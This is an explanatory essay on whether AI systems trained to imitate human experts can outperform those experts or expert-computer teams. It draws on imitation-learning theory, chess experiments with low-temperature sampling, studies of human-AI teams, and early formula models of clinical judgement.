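# Can AI That Imitates Human Experts Do More Than Experts Working With Computers?

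## What the question asks and what would answer it

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn by copying people. Developers collect a record of what experts did, such as the moves of strong chess players or the diagnoses doctors gave for a set of scans, and adjust a program until it predicts or reproduces what the experts did in each situation. Researchers call this imitation learning. Developers do not have to write down the rules that experts follow, which the experts themselves often cannot state. But the record contains only what people have already done, which raises doubt about how far such a system can go.

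An imaginary hospital trains a system on ten years of its radiologists' readings, and the system now reads scans as well as they do at a small fraction of the price. The question is whether it can do anything the radiologists could not already do with computers. They could already enlarge an image, measure a shadow, look up similar cases and send a hard one to a colleague. If not, the hospital has bought a cheaper version of existing work, meaning work that experts could already do, now done at lower cost or higher speed. This may be worth a great deal of money even if it adds no new ability.

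### What a system learns from

AI systems can learn from results as well as from experts' decisions. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and an election forecast turns out right or wrong. Outcome feedback is a training signal that comes from results like these rather than from what an expert did. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward, and the reward usually comes from outcome feedback. In self-play, one kind of reinforcement learning, a system improves by playing games against itself. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that self-play is not imitation, because the computer observes directly whether it has won.

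Feedback on outcomes is much harder to get in some fields than in others. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human from little more than the rules and a lot of computing power. AlphaZero completed its cycle of playing and improving in a few hours, while a similar cycle took driverless cars over two decades because a driving mistake can kill someone. Developers rely more on copying human experts when results are slow, dangerous or expensive to obtain.

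Search differs from both kinds of training in that the program tries out many possible continuations before it chooses an action. A chess program might use a sense of which moves look promising, copied from grandmasters, to narrow its options, then calculate what follows from each. That calculation could lead it to a move that none of those grandmasters would have considered.

Language models combine most of these ingredients. A language model is a system that developers first train to predict human-written text, and then usually train further by reinforcement learning. The first stage is large-scale imitation. Developers may add answers they paid people to write, which is still imitation, though of a much smaller group. They may also reward the model for answers that human raters prefer. This training is harder to classify. Ratings carry human judgement, but Cunningham notes that the target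 has changed from how people write answers to how they rate them, and most of us can recognise a good speech without being able to write one. Finally, developers may reward the model for results that a machine can check, such as a program that passes its tests.

Most current systems mix these methods, so a system's success does not by itself show what imitation achieved. If a language model finds a new proof, the cause might be the mathematics in its training data, reinforcement learning against a proof checker, or a search through thousands of failed attempts. The best way to separate these causes is to train two versions of the system, with and without the factor in question, and compare them. Developers do this less often than would be useful, so much of the evidence has to come from systems whose training history is simple enough to interpret.

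### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that an AI system "goes beyond" human experts may mean that it does better than the experts it copied, that it does better than an expert-computer team, or that it makes possible an activity that nobody did before because it was impossible or far too expensive. An expert-computer team is one or more skilled people who use software and make the final decisions. Chess players call such a team a centaur.

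Each of these claims can be true without the others. A system may outperform each of the hospital's radiologists and still lose to five of them conferring over the same scan. It may also be slightly worse than any of them and yet make a new activity possible, if it is cheap enough for a country to screen a population it could never have paid radiologists to screen. Whether this is a new activity or a cheaper version of an old one is a matter of degree, and depends on whether anyone was doing the work at the old price.

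### Four grades of "superhuman"

Even the claim about the experts who supplied the training data is vague until someone says which human performance counts. Cunningham distinguishes four grades. Write $q$ for a question, $a(q)$ for its correct answer, $\hat{a}_i(q)$ for the answer of expert $i$ out of $m$ experts, and $\bar{a}(q)$ for the system's answer. The symbol $E$ stands for the average over some chosen set of questions. The system's error is then the mean squared error

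$$E\left[(a(q)-\bar{a}(q))^2\right]$$

and the system reaches a grade if this error is no larger than the human error for that grade. The formulas below correct two slips in Cunningham's printed versions, which divide a sum over $m$ people by $n$ and, in the last grade, take the smallest signed error where the smallest squared error is meant.

| Grade | The system does at least as well as | Human error for that grade |
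|---|---|---|
| Weak | a typical expert | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E\left[(a(q)-\hat{a}_i(q))^2\right]$ |
| Medium | the average of the experts' answers | $E\left[\left(a(q)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat{a}_i(q)\right)^2\right]$ |
| Strong | the single best expert | $\min_i E\left[(a(q)-\hat{a}_i(q))^2\right]$ |
| Super-strong | whichever expert is closest on each question | $E\left[\min_i (a(q)-\hat{a}_i(q))^2\right]$ |

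Some invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Three experts each estimate three quantities.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20 | 50 | 80 | |
| Expert A | 20 | 53 | 77 | 6 |
| Expert B | 26 | 47 | 80 | 15 |
| Expert C | 17 | 56 | 86 | 27 |
| Average of the three answers | 21 | 52 | 81 | 2 |
| Closest expert on each question | 20 | 47 or 53 | 80 | 3 |

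The weak threshold is the average of 6, 15 and 27, which is 16. The strong threshold is 6, because A is the best expert. The medium threshold is only 2, because the experts err in different directions and averaging their answers cancels much of the error. Improving on individual judges by removing their inconsistent or idiosyncratic errors is called denoising.

The order changes if the experts share a mistake. Suppose all three read from a faulty instrument that adds 5 to every answer. Expert A's error rises to 31 and the error of the averaged answer rises to about 40, so matching the best expert is now harder than matching the average. This is why, as Cunningham says, nobody can rank the medium and strong grades in general. Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes, but outcome feedback can expose it.

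Cunningham proposes five mechanisms by which a system can outperform the experts it imitates. He thinks two of them, reducing noise and combining specialisms, are enough to reach the first three grades, but that the super-strong grade demands something more. In the table, however, a system that returned the average of the three answers would have an error of 2, below the super-strong threshold of 3, because on the second question the average is closer to the truth than any expert is. So even the top grade does not establish that a system has found something the experts could not have found together, since they could have calculated the same averages themselves.

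All four formulas also need a correct answer that does not come from the experts. Many tests of AI lack one because they treat human labels as the truth, so a system cannot score better than perfect agreement with those labels. This may be unavoidable when the question is what a sentence means, since a sentence means roughly what competent readers take it to mean. But a scan can be checked against a biopsy, which can show that the system was right and the radiologists were wrong. If the system were scored against the radiologists' readings, the same case would count as its mistake.

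### What the human team may use

None of the four grades involves experts using computers. The second claim needs a team baseline, which is a team of experts with computers to compare the system against, with its tools, time and budget stated. The first difficulty is deciding whether the team's tools may include the system being tested.

Suppose it may. Then the team has an easy way never to do worse on accuracy, which is to accept every answer that the system gives. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set the possibilities out by recording, for each yes-or-no decision, whether the person's first judgement, the system's output and the final decision were right. Two of the eight resulting patterns matter most. In corrective overriding the system is wrong, the person is right, and the person's judgement prevails. In detrimental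 overriding the system is right, the person is wrong, and the person's judgement again prevails. If the team always keeps an answer on which the person and the system agree, it follows that

$$\text{team accuracy} - \text{system accuracy} = P(\text{corrective overriding}) - P(\text{detrimental overriding}).$$

Suppose the system reads 90 of 100 scans correctly. The radiologist corrects 4 of its 10 errors but wrongly overrules 7 of its 90 correct readings. The team ends with 87 correct scans, three fewer than the system alone. If the radiologist had always deferred, there would have been no corrections and no mistaken overrides, and the team would have scored 90.

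A system can beat a team that has access to it only if the people on the team wrongly overrule it more often than they correct it, or if they slow it down when the task has a time limit or a budget.

People wrongly overrule AI often enough to matter. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI. They measured effects in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) splits its results by which side was stronger alone. When the person was stronger, the combination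 did better than the person alone by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one decision task from that work in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the team 69% and the person alone 55%. On those figures, people changed four more answers per hundred from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists some of the ways this happens, including when people reject correct advice because they don't understand it or step in where the system already does better.

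I̶t would be a mistake to read these averages as a verdict on expert teams.

The 2026 pool includes many participants who were not specialists, and its results vary enormously between experiments. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes include the AI alone. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples by hand. Still, the figures show that being able to defer to the AI helps a team less in practice than in theory. A trained team that knew the system's weak spots might do much better, or might learn not to intervene.

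If the team may not use the system, the comparison depends on which other tools they have. A system might outperform a radiologist who has a light box or measuring software, but not one who has last year's AI model. The team's time and budget matter as much. For many tasks, it is much easier to outperform one expert working for ten minutes than a panel of ten working for a week.

To find out whether imitating experts has given an AI system a new ability, it is most useful to compare the system with a team of experts who have the best other tools available and a realistic amount of time. Comparing the system with a team that also uses it shows whether people still add anything. Studies often report only one of these comparisons.

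### Are people with tools the right unit of comparison?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to comparing the system with a team that can't use it. In their view, human ability comes from knowledge and tools rather than biology. Modern people differ little in body and brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and better tools, and AI is one more of those tools. They think a technology matters for its power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They concede that chess is an exception, because it rewards fast calculation so heavily that a person in a human-AI team can hardly do better than defer to the AI. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully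 outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion.

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) had already parodied the general form of this argument in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which offers seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. The fifth is that "no machine could ever be larger than that same machine and a human together." The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, took up the joke in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group wrote that there may be a sense in which a person standing on a train is larger than the train, but that a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

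If the experts can always use the latest AI, every improvement in AI is by definition an improvement in what they can do. An AI system could go from useless to flawless and never come out ahead in the comparison, except where experts using it did worse than it would have done alone. By this standard, a novice who copies a chess program's moves counts as a superb player.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that advances in AI can improve the performance of both sides of the comparison, and they treat changing human ability as central to their case. That position is fair if the question is who holds power. A hospital that owns a system and can switch it off gains from the system's skill, however little its doctors contribute to each reading. But this comparison is a poor way to find out what the system can do that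 people with other tools cannot. Their prediction about forecasting is much more informative than the general argument because it defines the human side as a trained team with "simple automated tools", which can lose.

### Measuring strength in games

Board games avoid several of these difficulties. The result of a game does not depend on an expert's opinion, and people, programs and teams can all play one another. Players usually measure strength with the Elo rating, a score in which the gap between two players predicts their results. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

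$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. (Here $E_A$ is a predicted score, not the average error of the earlier formulas.) A player rated 2,800 who meets one rated 2,600 has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, or about 0.76, which means 76 points from 100 games. The formula does not say how many of those points come from wins and how many from draws. With a gap of 700 points the weaker side can expect fewer than two points in 100 games.

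Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and only if both players' ratings come from games against a common pool of opponents. A program that earned 3,500 against other programs is not necessarily 700 points better than a grandmaster who earned 2,800 against people. A human-computer team's rating also depends on its software, computer and time limit, so a faster computer or less time could change it.

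### Four facts to establish in each case

The cases that follow differ widely in subject and quality of evidence, but we need the same four facts about each before we can count it for or against the idea that copying experts produces new abilities.

1. What the developers copied. This includes whose decisions they used, and whether those people were leading experts or ordinary practitioners.
2. What outcome feedback they added. A system that learned from a million finished games has information that no record of expert moves contains. Search needs noting here too, since it can improve a system's choices without any further training.
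3. What the team baseline was: which people, with which tools, for how long and at what cost, and whether they had access to the system itself. Many studies compare a system with experts working alone, which leaves the second claim untested.
4. What kind of gain resulted. It may be better work, a cheaper version of the same work or a new activity, and one system can bring all three to different users.

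## How a system can outperform the people it copies

Cunningham proposes five mechanisms: noise, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. Experiments support noise and specialisation fairly well and interpolation to some extent. There is much less evidence for priors and tacit knowledge.

### Noise

Experts are inconsistent. The same doctor may read the same scan differently on Monday and on Friday, and two doctors may disagree about it on either day. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so that one judge's error says nothing about whether the others are wrong too. The majority is right when all three judges are right or when exactly two are:

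$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no single judge does better than 70%. Five such judges would reach about 84%.

As with averaged estimates, the gain disappears if all three judges always make the same mistakes, and the majority is then right only 70% of the time. If they always give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time.

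A system that answers as a randomly chosen judge would is right 70% of the time, like the judges. To reach 78.4%, it has to give the answer that most of them would give.

Reducing noise is enough to reach Cunningham's first three grades if the errors are independent enough. Statistical models of clinicians' judgements were an early example. An average of numerical estimates can sometimes pass the super-strong threshold too, but a vote on a fixed list of answers can't. At least one judge must have given the majority's answer, so whenever the majority is right, the closest judge is also right.

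### A chess program that learned from weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when copying has this effect and then tested it on chess. They say a model transcends its sources when it scores higher on average than the best expert who supplied its training data. This is the same as Cunningham's strong grade, except that the model has to beat the best expert and not just match them.

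Their theory assumes that the learner has unlimited data, that all the experts face the same mix of questions, and that each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer. If expert $i$ out of $k$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$, the best possible predictor reproduces their average:

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

This model's score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't be higher than the highest score in it. So under these assumptions, a perfect copy never beats the best expert.

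Low-temperature sampling can change this. A model of this kind gives a probability to each possible next move or word, and a program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest options. In the form that most language models use, the program replaces each probability $p(y)$ with

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

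(Zhang and colleagues give a variant that behaves the same way at temperatures near zero.) A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and a temperature of 0.1 raises the most likely move above 0.99. Near zero, the model nearly always plays the move that would win a vote among the experts.

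The main theorem is that the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, always choosing the likeliest answer would beat the best expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that it would in two situations. In one, a single expert gives the best answer apart from occasional random slips. In the other, each expert is perfect on one kind of question and guesses at random on the rest, and the test includes at least two kinds. With ten such experts and twenty legal moves, the right move gets a probability of 0.145, made up of 0.1 from the expert who knows it and 0.045 from the other nine's guesses. Every wrong move gets only 0.045. But if the other nine all favour the same wrong move instead of guessing at random, that move becomes the likeliest.

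Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on games from the online chess server Lichess. The full collection held about a billion games from 2023, but each model saw only games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and was given no board, rules or player ratings. The records included each game's result, but the researchers never rewarded the models for winning, so this was imitation learning.

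Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program set to three different levels. A model lost if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. The ratings use Glicko-2, a system related to Elo that also measures how uncertain each rating is. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

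The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. Over 100 games by the model with the lowest cap, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that players rated 1000 make reasonable moves for a while and then blunder, but don't all blunder in the same positions, so the vote avoids most of the blunders.

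In a shorter account of the work, Zhang and Malach (2024) report that the model with a rating cap of 1500 only reached about the level of the players it copied. The researchers' explanation is that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes them. In support, they found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the data sets with higher caps.

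This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. Zhang and colleagues compared three data sets that differ in skill as well as variety, and they could measure variety only in positions that many players had reached, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. All three models also finished near 1500, which might be the best a small network can do without being given the board position. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations. Maia 1, an earlier chess program with a different design, also plays at about 1500 after learning from players rated between 1100 and 1200, which is some evidence against a limit in the network.

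Zhang and Malach compare the effect to a beginner who plays chess in front of an auditorium full of players rated 1000 and always makes the move that most of them shout. The auditorium is also a good baseline for a human team, because those players, with a computer to count their votes, should play about as well as the model. The model therefore uses far fewer resources to do something they could already do together. Its level is also modest, since the average Lichess player is rated about 1500. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

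Researchers can't choose how independent real players' errors are, so Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each expert some true facts and some false ones, and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences stating what each expert believed. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. The correct answer can be the most common one even when only about twenty experts give it, because the other eighty give many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as a single expert.

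### Specialisation

People tend to write about what they know. Cunningham's example is that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, because those are the people who wrote most of the relevant text. (It may also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.)

Suppose the hydrologist and the entomologist are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each of them scores 60%. If four-fifths of the text on each subject comes from the person who knows it, a faithful copy scores

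$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.3=0.78.$$

This gain doesn't require a low temperature. The result that a perfect copy never beats the best expert doesn't apply here, because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer every question. The copy's score drops to 60% if the two experts write equally often about both subjects, and to 42%, worse than either expert, if each writes mostly about the other's field. Cunningham suspects that this last case resembles conspiracy theories and partisan politics, where the people who say the most are often the least accurate.

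Abreu and colleagues proved a version of this condition for two experts and then tested it on their invented facts. They gave each expert a few areas of knowledge, so that an expert might be right about only 1% or 10% of all the facts, and varied how far the experts kept to their own subjects. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better when the experts kept more to what they knew. Specialisation can therefore help where voting fails, because a misconception that most people share does little harm if those who hold it seldom write about the subject.

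Specialisation can also reach the first three grades. It can't beat the super-strong threshold, because the closest answer to a question is always at least as good as the most knowledgeable person's. A team can get much of the same benefit by sending each question to the right member. Cunningham imagines an image model that learns from a children's radiologist and a veterinary radiologist and outperforms both. But a hospital that employs both radiologists could pass each scan to the right one, so the model's advantage is speed and a lower price.

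### Interpolation

Interpolation means combining what different people know into an answer that none of them could give alone. For example, two drivers know that a delivery takes 15 minutes by the usual route. One has learned that avoiding the bridge cuts it to 9 minutes, and the other that avoiding the market cuts it to 11. Neither knows how long the delivery takes if they avoid both. A system that has learned from both drivers can work out that it takes 5 minutes, because one change saves 6 minutes and the other saves 4. This example has the same structure as one in Cunningham's formal model. The method works only if the two savings can be added together, so the answer is wrong if avoiding the bridge already takes the driver around the market.

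Interpolation can reach the super-strong grade because no individual has the answer. Cunningham's suggested example is translating between two languages when no living person speaks both. He knew of no explicit test of this, and he had no clear case of a question that a language model could answer and no human could.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required two facts from different experts, such as "What is the capital of the country where this person was born?" They trained a larger model, with about a billion adjustable parameters, until it recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, and also showed it 80,000 worked combinations in which a single expert knew both parts. On combinations that no expert could have answered, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing from which names and relations appear together. Varying the wording of the training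 text raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering, it answered more than 60% correctly.

So even a model that had learned both facts usually failed to combine them in one step. Writing out the steps helped a lot. But Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns interpolation back into specialisation, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

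Interpolation has an advantage over a team only when the right people would not otherwise meet. The two drivers could solve their problem in a short conversation, but two scientists with complementary results in distant fields may never learn of each other, and there are too many possible pairs for any organisation to introduce them all. A system that reliably combined such results might make a new activity possible, even if each pair of scientists could easily have combined their own results once introduced.

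### Priors and tacit knowledge

A prior is an assumption a learner brings to the data, for example that nearby cases will be similar or that patterns will repeat. Two learners with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same data. Cunningham imagines a language model that learns from centuries of astronomical observations and picks up a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model might give the astronomers' mistaken answer, because that is how people reply to such questions. But it might give the true position if it is asked to complete a sentence in an observer's log for that date.

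This mechanism could reach the super-strong grade, but Cunningham offers the astronomy case as a hypothetical and says he knows of no clear example. The mechanism also stretches the meaning of imitation. A person writes an observer's log, but its contents depend on where the planet was, so a model that predicts the log is learning from the world through human records. This is closer to learning from outcome feedback than to copying an expert's opinions.

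Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use to make judgements but cannot put into words. If a model learns to predict those judgements accurately, a computer can use it to search for the text or image that people would rate highest. People can't do this with their own judgement because they have to come up with each candidate before they can rate it. Cunningham cites Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham adds that the comparison may be unfair, because the raters used explicit criteria and the human writers may have had different aims.

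In principle, tacit knowledge can also reach the super-strong grade, but the copy of people's judgement is never perfect, so a search for the highest score tends to find cases that the copy overrates. A team could use its own tacit knowledge in much the same way by producing hundreds of drafts and choosing the best, but few teams have the resources to do this.

### What copying leaves out

The vote removes rare brilliant moves as well as rare blunders. Suppose a tenth of players would find a winning sacrifice in some position, while nearly half would play the same safe move. At low temperature the model plays the safe move every time, so it does worse than the players who found the sacrifice. A perfect copy gives zero probability to a move that nobody would play, whatever the temperature. Search or outcome feedback could find such a move. Abreu and colleagues call this kind of gain skill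 discovery and say that their framework does not cover it.

Experts also leave things out of the record. In Cunningham's model, if a person writes down only part of what they have seen, the copy will on average do worse than that person on questions the record does not cover. A surgeon's notes may contain the diagnosis and the procedure but not how the tissue felt, so a system that learns only from the notes has less information than the surgeon did.

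Long tasks cause another difficulty, because each action changes the situation for the next one. A small mistake can put a system in a situation its experts never faced, where it has no good examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. Cunningham quotes the computer scientists Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon, who call this the compounding error problem.

A short calculation gives the worst case. Suppose that the system makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it is in familiar situations, and that after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, so over $T$ steps the expected number of mistakes is at most

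$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

If the system could recover from each mistake immediately, it would be expected to make only $\varepsilon T$ mistakes. At one mistake per thousand steps, it would average 0.1 mistakes on a 100-step task with recovery and up to about 5 without it. On a 200-step task, it would average 0.2 with recovery and up to about 20 without it, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the worst case. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a more general bound for imitation learning, which also grows with the square of the length.

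Real systems often do better than this. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues played well enough to beat the players they had learned from, even though almost every position was new to them after about fifteen moves. Systems that learn from outcomes have an advantage here because they practise in the situations their own actions create.

### Does human ability set a ceiling?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model that learns to predict human text is not limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a person can be harder than being that person. His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's writer can easily multiply 53 by 61 and write "3233, 53, 61". A model that has read only as far as 3233 has to factor it to predict what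 comes next, and for large enough primes no known method can do this in a reasonable time. Much other text also reports things its writers could not have predicted, such as the result of an experiment or the day's news.

Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is "harder than being an actual human." In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic objected that being human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people do better at most things people attempt. The critic accepted the weaker claim that human ability is not enough to predict all human text. Yudkowsky needs only this weaker claim to show that training can keep rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

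But it doesn't show that a model will improve that far. Lists of large primes make up a tiny part of human writing, so getting all of them wrong barely affects a model's training loss. Better prediction may also fail to produce better answers. Under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues, a perfect predictor of players rated 1000 that samples at a temperature of 1 will play like one of them, including the blunders. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors. She may be more capable than that person, but she makes the same errors while playing the part. To get more from a model, someone has to move it away from faithful imitation, perhaps by lowering the temperature, changing the prompt or training it further.

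The independent writer Gwern Branwen points to the breadth of knowledge in large language models. Such a model has absorbed more of Wikipedia than any reader and has been trained on more programming languages than any programmer has seen, although a specialist may know a few of them better. Any single answer may sound like one person with limited knowledge, but the rest of the knowledge is still in the model. Branwen argues that saying this knowledge can never be used together is a very strong claim, because it means that no prompt or further training could bring it out. One reply was that the knowledge might be scattered, with some of it appearing only when the prompt resembles the writing of a particular kind of person.

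Gwern is surely right that such a model knows more than any individual, but a team with a library and a search engine can also look up almost anything that somebody has written down. His argument matters more if the model can combine what it knows, and the results of Abreu and colleagues suggest caution about that. Their model had learned nearly all the separate facts but still failed on about two-thirds of the combinations when it had to answer in one step. It did much better when it wrote out the steps, which supports Gwern's view that a model's first answers understate what it can do. A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities to language models or mostly brings out existing ones, and much of the evidence comes from mathematics.

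Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks imitation has a deeper limit. He points out that if nobody had ever played Go, imitation learning could not have produced a program that plays it, because there would have been nothing to copy. Self-play still could have, since AlphaZero learned without human games. Humans also developed language and science without anyone to imitate.

This shows that imitation can't start a field from nothing, but it applies much less to fields with a long human record, where copying might be a good start and the mechanisms above could take a system past individual experts. Byrnes therefore gives a stronger version of the argument, in which a model receives the full history of how AlphaZero improved, from its first random games up to grandmaster level, and has to continue the improvement by prediction alone, with no more self-play and no change to its parameters.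 He is confident that it would not reach the level that AlphaZero reaches with more training. Gwern thinks he overrates the difficulty, because a language model could write out board positions, look ahead in text and then learn from the better estimates. But that learning would change the model's parameters, and if the estimates eventually depend on who won, the improvement comes from outcome feedback.

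In the discussion of his 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes suggests a test for language models. Developers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training text. They would then put several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that the model would fail because linear algebra has many concepts that build on one another, and the model has only a fixed number of processing steps to make sense of the books before it writes each word. A student can learn to answer such questions because her brain changes over weeks of study.

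Others in the discussion replied that the model could write explanations for itself as it worked, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. Byrnes answered that these notes would just be more textbook material, which the model would have to understand from scratch at every step. If extra software updated the parameters during the task, he would credit the learning to that software, not to imitation. Nobody had run the experiment when he described it, so his prediction remains a guess, though it is unusually testable. One of his critics also doubts that the answer matters much for AI research itself, where plenty of progress may be possible with concepts already in the training data.

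## Early copies of experts: models of clinical judgement and expert systems

Psychologists have been running a much simpler experiment on copying experts since the 1960s. They ask an expert to judge a set of cases, fit a formula to the answers, and check whether the formula or the expert comes closer to the truth. Researchers call this judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also called bootstrapping. As early as 1923, Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, proposed using linear formulas to find out how corn judges reached their judgements.

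*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) classes the method as a type of expert system. Most people use that term for programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules taken from specialists. The main difference is that developers of bootstrapping models infer the rules from an expert's decisions, whereas the builders of those programs mostly asked specialists to state them.

### Replacing a judge with a formula

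A linear formula multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds the results. Suppose an admissions officer rates four applicants to a nursing course from their test and interview scores.

| Applicant | Test | Interview | Officer's rating | Formula's rating | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 70 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 70 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 80 |

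The researcher chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the formula's ratings and the officer's. Here the resulting formula is twice the test score plus the interview score. This step does not use the final marks. The formula then rates later applicants in the officer's place.

Researchers usually measure accuracy by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The officer's ratings have a correlation of 0.87 with the final marks, and the formula's ratings have a correlation of 0.95. The formula is more accurate than the officer it copies, even though it was built without using the final marks.

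This happens because the formula drops the officer's departures from the usual weights, such as the extra point for applicant D. If those departures were whims, the formula is better without them. But the officer may have noticed that applicants who are strong on both scores do even better than the sum suggests, in which case the formula omits a real insight. We need experiments to find out which effect matters more.

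### Goldberg's psychologists

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis and had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that produces a profile of eleven scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic from these profiles alone. The task seemed poorly suited to linear formulas because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores rather than their sum.

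Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings. The table gives the correlation of each set of predictions with the actual diagnoses.

| Source of the predictions | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula fitted to a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate formula fitted to a psychologist | 0.43 |
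| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it came from. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons, so the result didn't depend on using the same cases for fitting and testing. In one of the seven groups of patients, however, the typical psychologist did clearly better than the typical formula (0.20 versus 0.13).

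The gain from copying was small. A formula copying a typical psychologist added 0.03 to the psychologist's own correlation, while the formula fitted to the diagnoses added 0.18. There was little reason to copy the psychologists when outcomes were known, so Goldberg recommended the method for cases without reliable records of what happened.

The averaged ratings of the 29 psychologists also beat the typical formula. When Goldberg fitted a formula to these averages, it did slightly worse than the averages, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. This is strong evidence that the formulas worked by removing noise. A panel could do the same and more, but every member would have to read every profile, whereas a formula takes almost no effort to use once fitted.

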